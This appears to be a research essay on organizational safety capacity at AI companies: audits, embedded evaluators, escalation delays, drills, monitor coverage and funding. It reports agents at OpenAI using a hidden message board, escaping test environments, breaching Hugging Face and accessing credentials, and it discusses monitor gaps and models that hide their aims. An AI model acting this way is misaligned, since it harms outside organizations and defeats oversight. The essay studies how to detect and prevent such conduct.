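An auditor can look at records that the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including how it makes safety decisions, because the way staff use a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions, so an audit at a high level could still be very critical of the company.

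At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At the third, they take still less for granted, and at the fourth, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think the third and fourth are feasible yet.

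Under this proposal, auditors would periodically examine slow-changing features such as governance and safety culture, do extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases, and use software to monitor for changes between reviews. A conclusion would expire when the facts behind it changed. This suits AI companies better than an annual certificate, because a reorganization like OpenAI's in July 2026 could make a month-old description of a company's safety team wrong.

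Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. They do take the risk of weak audits seriously, and want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and to answer to a supervisory body that can withdraw their accreditation.

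Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for placing assessors inside a company. Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on things that no test of a model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

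### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access close to that of its own employees. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all the information that bears on safety, so it wants outsiders to examine that information and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

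These terms give METR much more freedom than it had a few weeks earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes access of limited scope.

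| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with no published end date | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI must approve, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
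| Access | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in a few preset categories, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

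The restrictions on talking to staff matter especially for judging an organization. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors could use those messages to trace how a warning travelled from one team to the next. Without that access, they depend on employees who know that the company has approved them to speak.

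OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The terms also have some strengths. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI cannot remove material from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable.

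Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The programme also leaves out much of what an organizational audit would cover. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may later test its monitors. Goodfire, the fourth organization, will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of the four has announced plans to examine why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, or whether people in the same position today would feel free to stop a similar one.

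Some critics doubt that embedded assessors can be a meaningful check, even on Anthropic's more generous terms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

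Gyges's criticism is strongest if people expect METR to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. METR can measure without that power if it sees the relevant records and can publish what it finds. The more serious problem for measurement is that Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, which gives METR a reason to be careful about what it writes. A law requiring companies to accept an assessor would reduce this pressure, especially if the company did not choose the assessor.

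METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning.

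### METR's October review of Anthropic

An earlier METR review shows how much can depend on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but the reviewers had worked under older terms. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

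Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because its safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

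The review could establish whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence in its report. It could also compare the report's public and internal versions. That comparison produced its most useful finding about the organization, which was that someone who read only the public version would have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

The October review could not establish whether the report was complete or whether staff behaved as it described. To do that, METR would have needed to sample alerts, follow each one to the person who handled it, and ask employees about problems the report had left out. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had a somewhat broader basis because it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

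The low risk is limited evidence of organizational capacity because it comes from the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a badly run company can have low risk for the same reason. That protection disappears as models improve, perhaps within months. Anyone using the review to judge Anthropic's management should therefore pay more attention to its comments on monitoring and methods than to its overall agreement that risk was low.

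### Measuring how people respond

Surveys and documents record what people say they would do. Companies also have records of what people did, and from these they could calculate leading indicators, measures meant to reveal weakness before an accident happens. Four seem especially useful for AI companies:

- Escalation delay is the time from when an employee first notices a warning to when it reaches someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it.
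- Drill response time is the time from a simulated warning to the correct action.
- The share of activity monitored is the proportion of what models do inside the company that a working monitor examines.
- The share of corrective actions finished is the proportion of promised repairs and changes that the company has completed by their deadlines.

Ordinary warnings are much more common than disasters, so these measures can be far more precise than a count of accidents. If staff handle 200 comparable warnings in a year and escalate 20 of them late, the company can estimate that its long-run rate of late escalation is between about 6% and 15%. But nobody has yet shown that AI companies with shorter delays have fewer severe incidents, although the Hugging Face breach gives a good reason to expect it.

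### Escalation delay in the Hugging Face breach

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorized message board. On July 19, about eight weeks later, an alert led staff to begin stopping the evaluation. The delay was 22 days if counted from June 27, when responders traced a security alert to that evaluation.

The interval could also be measured to a different endpoint. Staff opened a security incident on July 5 and shut down the last version of the model on July 29.

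| Start of the clock | Incident opened, July 5 | Alert that led to the stop, July 19 | Last version shut down, July 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board seen, late May | About 6 weeks | About 8 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Alert traced to the evaluation, June 27 | 8 days | 22 days | 32 days |

July 19 is a better end point for measuring the delay than July 5, because only then did staff begin to stop the agents. A company that wanted to look good could choose July 5 and report a delay of eight days from the June 27 alert, but the leaders of that day's response did not know about the message board, so they could not act on it. The company could even report a delay of almost zero, because the on-call staff received the alert promptly. If the aim is to measure when staff understood the incident, July 19 is still too early, because nobody connected the agents to Hugging Face until the following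 day.

The starting date is just as easy to manipulate. Soon after the breach became public, The Decoder, counting from July 9, reported that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realization that its own models were responsible. The measured delay grew to about eight weeks only after OpenAI disclosed in August what its staff had seen in May and June. If companies had to publish their delays, some managers might discourage people from writing down early suspicions, since each note could be used as the starting date.

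An embedded assessor could prevent some of this by choosing incidents at random and finding the earliest message about each one. The company should agree on the start and end points in advance, and count a warning from when someone first saw it, even if nobody recognized its importance until later. Otherwise, the warnings that staff misunderstood, which are often the most important ones, would be missing from the figures.

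### Drills

A company can use drills to measure how quickly its staff would respond to an incident. It could plant a harmless fake warning, such as a log that seems to show an agent sending messages outside its test environment, and time how long people take to notice it, reach the right manager and pause the run. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so a drill would mostly measure how long people take to give that instruction.

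Managers can most easily get a good result by announcing the drill or holding it when the best engineers are at work. They can also repeat the same simple scenario until everyone knows the answer. An outside assessor should therefore choose the scenario and the time, and include nights, holidays and the week before a release.

Averages can hide the slowest response, which is the most important result. If staff respond within ten minutes in nine drills and take six hours in the tenth, the median is ten minutes and the mean is 45. The agents at OpenAI needed only one slow response, so the company should report the slowest case and explain it. It should also record whether people chose the right action, because a team that cares only about speed will learn to pause everything or dismiss every alarm.

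### How much of the activity is monitored?

A company that monitors 99% of its AI activity may still have a serious gap. If its models complete a million tasks a month, 10,000 go unmonitored, and these could include every hacking test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had such a gap before the breach, because its monitors did not cover the evaluations that went wrong. A company should therefore report the share it monitors for each kind of work, starting with the most dangerous.

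Companies can also improve the figure by leaving things out of the total. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no other incidents of similar severity, which is reassuring. But the original search had also covered everything that staff believed was relevant. Anthropic could have honestly reported a share of 100% after that search, and the figure would have been wrong because staff had misjudged which tests could reach the internet.

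Counting monitored transcripts does not show whether the monitor works, either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed in one of its classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous content. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such problems, which a coverage figure alone would not have revealed.

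Companies can check their monitors by inserting records of known bad behaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. If a monitor covers 95% of activity but recognizes only 60% of the planted examples, it should catch about 57% of similar behaviour. The people who build the monitor should not choose the examples, since they may pick the kinds it already recognizes. Even a good result would not show how well the monitor detects bad behaviour that nobody has thought of.

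### Unfinished repairs

After an incident, companies usually publish a list of improvements, but readers seldom learn how many they complete. On August 31, Anthropic described changes it had made since July and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. OpenAI announced new escalation rules that month while it was still deciding who would have which powers. To calculate the share of promises a company has kept, an outsider would need a complete list of them, with an owner, a deadline and evidence of completion for each.

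The share of promised repairs a company completes on time may be the easiest measure to game. If a company promises nine training sessions and one redesign of its network, it can hold the training sessions, report 90% completion and leave the original vulnerability unfixed. It can also split easy jobs into several items, quietly extend deadlines or close an item as soon as someone writes a new policy. Reporting the most serious repairs separately would help, as would listing every deadline the company has changed.

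An assessor should also check that finished repairs work. A simple list would have shown OpenAI's July 5 repair of its shared service as complete, but the agents got out again three days later. An assessor who had recreated the agents' earlier behaviour in a drill before the restart might not have marked the repair complete.

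## What could AI companies and funders pay for?

AI companies can provide some kinds of organizational capacity that outside funders cannot. For example, only OpenAI can let an evaluator halt an OpenAI training run, or leave two weeks unscheduled before a launch. OpenAI's leaders can reject what their safety advisers recommend, so a donor who paid for more advisers would not give those advisers more power. Outside funders are better placed to pay for people AI companies do not control, such as independent evaluators and whistleblowers' lawyers.

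### What OpenAI's response cost in 2026

OpenAI's spending after the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of what such investments cost. The best-known figures all come from OpenAI and are easy to misread.

OpenAI's August 18 statement did not give the cost of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The disruption went beyond that pause, because many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still on hold that day until staff could move them to more secure environments. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that the breach also led to a 59% cut in one class of GPU allocation (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). If a company releases a new model every six months, two weeks is about 8% of the cycle. The company probably loses less than that, because its staff and chips can do other work during the pause, but a rival that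 keeps training gains the full two weeks.

The 20% figure for monitoring, from the same August statement, means that for every $100 OpenAI spends on running the models it monitors, it spends roughly another $20 on monitoring them. If those models accounted for a quarter of the company's computing bill, monitoring would add 5%, not 20%, to the total. The overhead varies between workloads. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need far more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead.

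The third cost is OpenAI's review of its agents' records, at more than $500,000 a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) credits a Guardian article of October 3, which drew on a post OpenAI had published that week. OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of records for cases in which its models had changed websites or used passwords and other credentials. It estimated that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much English text without a break.

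Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, describes the daily cost as covering the whole investigation. Bot Mutiny attributes it to the AI that sifts the records, in which case the salaries of the people involved are extra. At $500,000 a day, a month of review costs $15 million, about as much as 70 of the company's heaviest users of coding agents spend in the same time, at the $7,000 a day each that The News International reports. OpenAI planned to add computing power, so the daily cost may have risen since.

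This money mostly pays for learning about past failures. On September 29, for example, the review found that agents had accessed non-public data about bushfires on a New South Wales government website in June. The figure also leaves out what others spent. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*), and each had to work out whether it had a problem. Australia's government told its departments to take stock of their ageing computer systems.

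### People, time and pay inside a company

Alerts arrive at all hours, and covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six after allowing for holidays, illness and training. A company that wants two people on duty at once, one to examine an alert and one with authority to pause the run, needs about twelve. At $500,000 per person, the team costs $6 million a year, as much as OpenAI's record review costs in twelve days.

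Research managers have to agree beforehand that these people can interrupt their work. If the arrangement succeeds, staff will handle a warning at three on a Sunday morning as well as one on a Tuesday afternoon. The most likely cause of failure is overload. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their usage is growing faster than other teams'. If agent activity doubles and the same share of it sets off alerts, the same twelve people will have twice as many alerts to handle and may start to dismiss them too quickly.

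Experienced hires from aviation or nuclear power could help with that, since both industries have had to design alarms that tired people still take seriously. David Robinson, who never met a colleague at OpenAI with such a background, wanted AI companies to adopt "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). A former nuclear shift supervisor could redesign how responders hand over an incident. Researchers would have to spend time explaining how a training run works, and managers would have to let the newcomer change procedures. The company could record each recommendation and what managers did about it. If nothing has changed after a year, it has probably hired someone for appearances. The newcomer might also impose routines designed for machinery that stays the same for decades. Pairing the supervisor with an evaluator who knows how models misbehave would reduce that risk.

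For internal audit to work, the chief executive has to accept an auditor whose budget and job depend on the board. The auditor's most useful work would be to pick alerts at random and follow each one from when it appeared until somebody dealt with it. If staff mishandle one alert in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mishandled alert. If they mishandle one in fifty, the chance falls to 45%, so the auditor should sample more heavily from the most dangerous tests. Good audits would let the board learn of a weakness before an outsider finds it, which is unlikely if the auditor only checks paperwork.

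Spare time is harder to defend in a budget because it looks like waste. In the simplest model of a queue, one evaluator handles requests that arrive at random and take a day each on average. If the evaluator is busy 80% of the time, a new request waits an average of four days. At 95%, it waits 19 days. A company that fills its evaluators' calendars gets a little more work done but waits much longer for answers, including answers to urgent questions nobody had planned for. Product managers have to leave the free days alone even when a launch is late and they are tempted to use them. The company could track how long unexpected test results wait before somebody investigates them, and whether that wait grows in the weeks before a release.

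Bonuses tied to release dates can undo investments in safety culture. If everyone on a project receives $50,000 for releasing a model by the end of June, an evaluator whose findings delay the release into July costs every colleague that money. The board could pay the bonus on a fixed date whether or not the model has been released. It should not reward low incident counts, because that pays people not to report incidents. The board can judge a new scheme by whether people who delayed a release for good reasons later earn as much, and get promoted as often, as their colleagues. Even a well-designed bonus may be too small to influence employees who own company shares, since someone with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 5%.

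Drills require little besides staff time, and they are the easiest of these purchases to evaluate because a company can start them on some teams before others.

### What outside funders could buy

| Grant | What would change | Who must cooperate | Sign of success | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training auditors | More people could examine how a company makes safety decisions | Companies that supply practice cases, and experienced auditors who teach | Two newly trained teams reach similar conclusions from the same records | Trainees learn only to check forms, or AI companies hire them all |
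| Independent evaluators | Evaluators could turn down a company's terms without running out of money | Companies that give them access | They publish unwelcome findings and keep their access | The company ends the arrangement |
| Legal help for whistleblowers | Employees could get advice before deciding whom to tell | Lawyers who understand both AI and trade secrets | People ask for advice early, while a problem is still small | Employees fear that contacting a lawyer will expose them |
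| Secondments from other industries | An accident investigator or airline safety manager could spend a year or two in AI | The home employer, which keeps the person's job open | The host still uses the new procedures after the person leaves | The person leaves just after learning enough to be useful |
| Research on measures | Companies would learn which leading indicators predict trouble | Companies that share comparable data | A measure predicts near misses in teams that the researchers had not yet studied | Companies share only flattering data |
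| Management of safety nonprofits | Evaluators and research groups could hire managers and build up reserves | The nonprofits' leaders and boards | Work continues when a key person leaves | Administration grows and the work doesn't |

Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, AI companies, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how many audits take place and how good they are. They also want philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research and trials that would make the most demanding kinds of audit technically possible and affordable. They propose an auditor accreditation programme with several levels and specialties. One specialty could cover how organizations make decisions, because auditing that takes different skills from testing a model.

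Some money is already going into this work. AVERI, the nonprofit where Brundage works, promotes independent audits of AI companies. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has invited proposals on AI governance, including the policies of frontier companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets people inside AI companies anonymously ask outside experts questions. The service is useful well before anyone needs a lawyer, because employees often do not know whether an odd result is dangerous or routine.

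A legal fund would have to divide its money between many short consultations and a few long disputes. If early advice takes 20 hours per person at $500 an hour, $1 million pays for advice to 100 people. One contested dismissal that goes to court could cost $500,000. Early advice probably prevents more harm per dollar, but few employees will take a risk if they expect to face a rich company alone afterwards, so a fund needs some money for court cases too. Brundage and colleagues also want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours to protect people who do safety research and auditing in good faith. These would prevent some legal disputes.

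Nonprofit evaluators can also lose warnings between teams or depend on one overworked person, so grants for their management may be more useful than they look. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If two of them resigned in the same month, the team would lose a third of its members and perhaps the only person who knew how a particular monitor worked. A funder could pay for a deputy to each project leader and for enough savings to cover a year without new grants. Those savings would also make it easier for an evaluator to turn down a company that offered bad terms.

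A funder that pays for audits should also plan how to stop. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and to specify that frontier companies need insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. If buyers and insurers came to expect audits, companies would have their own reasons to pay for them, and philanthropists could fund something else.

### Subsidy, dependence and show

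The objection that grants subsidize rich companies is right about most work done inside them. OpenAI's record review would use up AVERI's two-year fundraising goal in 26 days. A company that can absorb a 20% monitoring overhead without charging its customers does not need a donor to pay for its on-call staff. Free help can also replace spending the company would have done anyway. A funder can check for this by asking the company to disclose its budget for the same work before and after the grant. If the company's own spending falls by $1 million after a $1 million grant, total spending on the work has not increased.

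The case for grants is stronger where the company should not be the buyer, as with a lawyer for its own employees, or where the benefit goes to others, because a company may spend too little on preventing harm it does not pay for. For example, the organizations that had to check their systems after OpenAI's notices bore part of the cost of its agents' behaviour. Still, a law that made developers pay those costs would correct the incentive more directly than a grant.

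The worry that evaluators grow dependent on the companies they assess is harder to answer. OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to review the Hugging Face breach, but set the terms of the review itself. According to Fortune (2026), the review covered only about a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that period. The reviewers had only six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the internal model largely responsible for the attack, according to another Fortune article (2026), and OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs.

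A larger grant would not have changed any of those terms. Philanthropic money removes an evaluator's need for fees, but the company still controls access to its premises and records, and the schedule. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is for every large developer to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to appoint auditors. A developer that wanted to refuse a particular auditor would have to explain why to that body. Funders can also introduce conflicts of interest. An evaluator who relies on a donor with shares in an AI company is still indirectly dependent on that company, so evaluators should publish who pays them and what those donors own.

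Some spending on safety culture is for show. A company can fund a safety prize, a speaker series and posters without changing any release date. A funder can guard against this by asking, before paying, which decision the money could change. An auditor's report to the board could change whether a training run resumes, while a workshop on values probably could not change any particular decision. The funder could also pay in two halves and release the second only after the company has published at least one result it would have preferred to hide.

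A safety programme can still be genuine when someone pays for it. The nurses in Michigan's infection project used supplies and checklists that somebody had to buy. A programme is more likely to be fake when staff feel that outsiders have imposed it, as many did in the English hospitals that tried to repeat the Michigan project. A company's sacrifices are usually better evidence of its safety culture than its statements. OpenAI's two-week pause, for example, is better evidence than a new statement of values would have been, because it held up the company's own research.

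### A trial of drills

Suppose an AI company has 24 teams that run models with access to tools, each with its own on-call staff. If managers chose which teams started drills first, they would probably pick the keenest teams or those that had just had an incident, and either choice would make the results misleading. The company could instead let outside researchers randomly divide the teams into four groups of six, with a new group starting drills every two months.

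| Group | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waiting | Drills | Drills | Drills | Drills |
| B | Waiting | Waiting | Drills | Drills | Drills |
| C | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Drills | Drills |
| D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Drills |

Every team eventually gets the drills, which makes managers more willing to take part. After each drill, the team discusses what went wrong. To measure the drills' effect, the researchers also need to give short unannounced tests to all 24 teams, including those still waiting for drills. Because each test also gives a team a little practice, the researchers should keep tests rare and give no feedback until the trial ends, unless they find a serious weakness. For example, if nobody on a team can stop a run, the researchers should say so at once and record that they did.

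Each team takes two tests every two months. In one, the planted warning shows something dangerous, such as an agent reading another team's passwords. In the other, the warning looks alarming but has a harmless explanation that staff can find in the records. Without the harmless cases, a team could get a perfect score by pausing everything.

Before the trial starts, the researchers publish the two outcomes they will measure. The first is correct escalation, which means that within 30 minutes a dangerous warning reaches someone with authority to stop the run, together with the facts that person needs. The second is response time, measured from when the warning becomes visible to when someone takes the right action. If nobody has acted after four hours, the researchers end the test and record four hours, because leaving such cases out would make the worst teams look fast. Publishing these rules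 in advance prevents anyone from trying ten measures and reporting only the one that improved.

Random order helps because other things change during the year. Suppose that in the first two months, teams escalate 12 of the 24 dangerous warnings correctly (50%). In months 5 and 6, the 12 teams with drills get 9 of 12 right (75%), and the 12 waiting teams get 7 of 12 (58%). The waiting teams have improved too, perhaps because the company bought a better paging system. The drills' own contribution is therefore the difference between 75% and 58%, or about 17 percentage points, rather than the 25 points a before-and-after comparison would show.

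Over ten months, the trial produces 60 dangerous tests of teams with drills and 60 of teams without. If teams with drills escalate correctly in 75% of these tests and teams without drills in 50%, the difference is 25 points, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 42. The true range would be wider because results from the same team resemble one another and the analysis must account for changes over time. A trial of this size could therefore detect a large improvement but would probably miss a 10-point one. Several companies could run the same trial and combine their results, which would also show whether the effect depends on one unusually good manager.

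The whole exercise is cheap. It takes 2,400 hours of staff time if five people spend an hour on each of the 240 tests and ten people spend two hours on each of 60 drills. At $250 an hour, that is $600,000, slightly more than the cost of one day of OpenAI's record review. The company should pay for the staff time. A funder could pay the outside researchers, on condition that they may publish the result even if the drills fail.

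A few practical problems could ruin the trial. Two teams that share on-call staff have to be in the same group, or the waiting team will learn from the other. Staff may start to assume every strange alert is a test, so one person outside the teams has to know about each test and cancel it if a real incident begins. Employees also need a promise their managers will not see individual scores.

Even a clear success would not show that drills prevent severe incidents, which are too rare to measure over ten months at one company. The trial also could not show how long the benefit lasts, because no waiting teams remain for comparison once the last group has started. People who respond perfectly in a drill might hesitate in a real emergency, when pausing could lose them a bonus or delay the launch of a model worth billions. Companies that volunteer for such a trial probably take safety more seriously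 than those that refuse, so the results might not apply elsewhere. Teams could also become very good at handling planted warnings but still overlook behaviour that nobody had thought to put in a scenario, such as agents leaving notes for one another in a shared software service.

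## Is organizational capacity as important as technical research?

Drills can teach staff to respond to warnings they recognize, but they do little about a danger that nobody knows how to detect. Finding such dangers is mostly a job for technical researchers, and many people in AI safety think technical research should come first. Others think companies will fail to use the methods they already have. Still others think competition will lead companies to neglect both technical and organizational work unless somebody outside enforces it. A funder choosing between a research grant, an on-call team and a campaign for regulation needs to know how strong each argument is.

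### The case for capacity as the bottleneck

A common plan is to use weaker AI to help align stronger AI. In 2023, Raemon argued that this plan needs an organization that can go slowly and stop. Each time a company makes its AI more capable, someone has to ask whether the next version is safe to run, and an indefinite pause has to be a real option. Raemon thinks a company that can't do this is in effect planning a catastrophe, even if its technical ideas are sound.

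Pausing a dangerous AI project can fail even when leaders mean well. The signs of danger are subtle, and people are slow to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan. Managers who pause a project have to find other work for its staff, and they may delay the pause if they haven't prepared for that. Employees who fear for their jobs will press for a restart. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave for a less careful company and take their knowledge with them.

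Raemon concluded that this kind of competence must be among a company's top three priorities, while people at AI companies seemed to put it in their top seven. Raemon admitted that the ranking came from personal experience of trying to change organizations and might not persuade anyone else. The pauses of 2026 only partly support the argument. They show that large AI companies can stop, but OpenAI stopped after a breach, and the plan requires a company to stop before one.

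One of Anthropic's technical plans also depends on organizational capacity. Anthropic would audit a model several times during training. If an audit found signs of misalignment, staff would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment seemed infeasible. Somebody has to decide how many failures justify that change. Suppose that an audit wrongly passes a misaligned model one time in ten, and that the company makes ten attempts, all of which produce misaligned models. If the audit's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of these models passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A team in a hurry could then release that model, sincerely believing it was aligned.

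In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) is skeptical, for almost any goal, that revolutionary intellectual work is the "whole game". He suspects that some people believe otherwise because they dislike the alternatives. Many useful measures need people who communicate well, know the current technology and have a good reputation with regulators.

This is an argument for practical work in general more than for better management inside AI companies. Karnofsky counts alignment research among the things that help. He also expects even the best companies to employ many incompetent or reckless people, and thinks the world might get through anyway, much as a bed net with holes can still protect someone from malaria. His *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* named standards and monitoring, and information security, as the measures that got too little attention. It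 also listed careful AI companies, but many readers thought such companies did more harm than good. The worry is reasonable, because a better-organized company may also build dangerous AI sooner.

### The case for technique first

A careful company without a working alignment method can only stop development. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, someone asked Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, whether the outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He answered, "Technical difficulties." He said that even if a handful of projects coordinated perfectly, someone else would build the dangerous system between three months and two years later.

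A pause in AI development gives researchers time to work on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarizes a technical plan for a responsible company with a lead of up to a year. One option is for that company to stop making its AI more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that the new leader could use. According to the plan, chief executives are unlikely to agree to this, and the new leader might ignore the research. But if the pause did any good, much of the benefit would come from the methods researchers found in the meantime.

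Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI developers can borrow the methods of careful engineers until they understand AI much better. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built devices for missiles and spacecraft. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI?*, Byrnes explains that these colleagues knew exactly what each device was supposed to do. A sensor had to report one quantity at a fixed rate, within set limits of error, under known conditions. With those requirements and a detailed understanding of how the sensor worked, they could test it before it flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time.

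Byrnes's question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Nobody can write a full specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because it is valuable for doing things that nobody has thought of yet. Tests in a safe environment may also be a poor guide to how the AI will behave in a very different one. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may still fail at high speed in cold rain.

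Byrnes calls these engineering methods the bare minimum and hopes that researchers will learn enough about AI to use them. The argument is strongest against certifying an AI system in advance and weaker against practices such as stop authority. An aircraft carrier's crew cannot list everything that might go wrong either, but sailors still halt flight operations when something looks odd.

If a model hides its aims, passes every test and leaves no suspicious records, competent people who follow good rules will approve it. METR's October review of Anthropic attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, so this problem may grow as models improve.

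Culture also changes slowly. By Raemon's count, the improvement at Genesis Health System took eight years, and in 2023 Raemon knew people who expected AGI sooner than that. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) therefore plans for a company that is rushed, bad at safety and unwilling to devote much to it. In this scenario, ten worried employees have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. They can use only techniques that need few resources and are easy for other teams to comply with, because managers will remove anything that gets in the way. Researchers outside the company can help by developing such techniques in advance.

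A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost anything useful changes someone else's work, and that even getting information means bothering other teams. The commenter expected the ten to get closer to 0.3% of the computing power than 3%, but agreed that they could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. Somebody with more authority than the ten would still have to act on what they found.

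### The case for outside pressure

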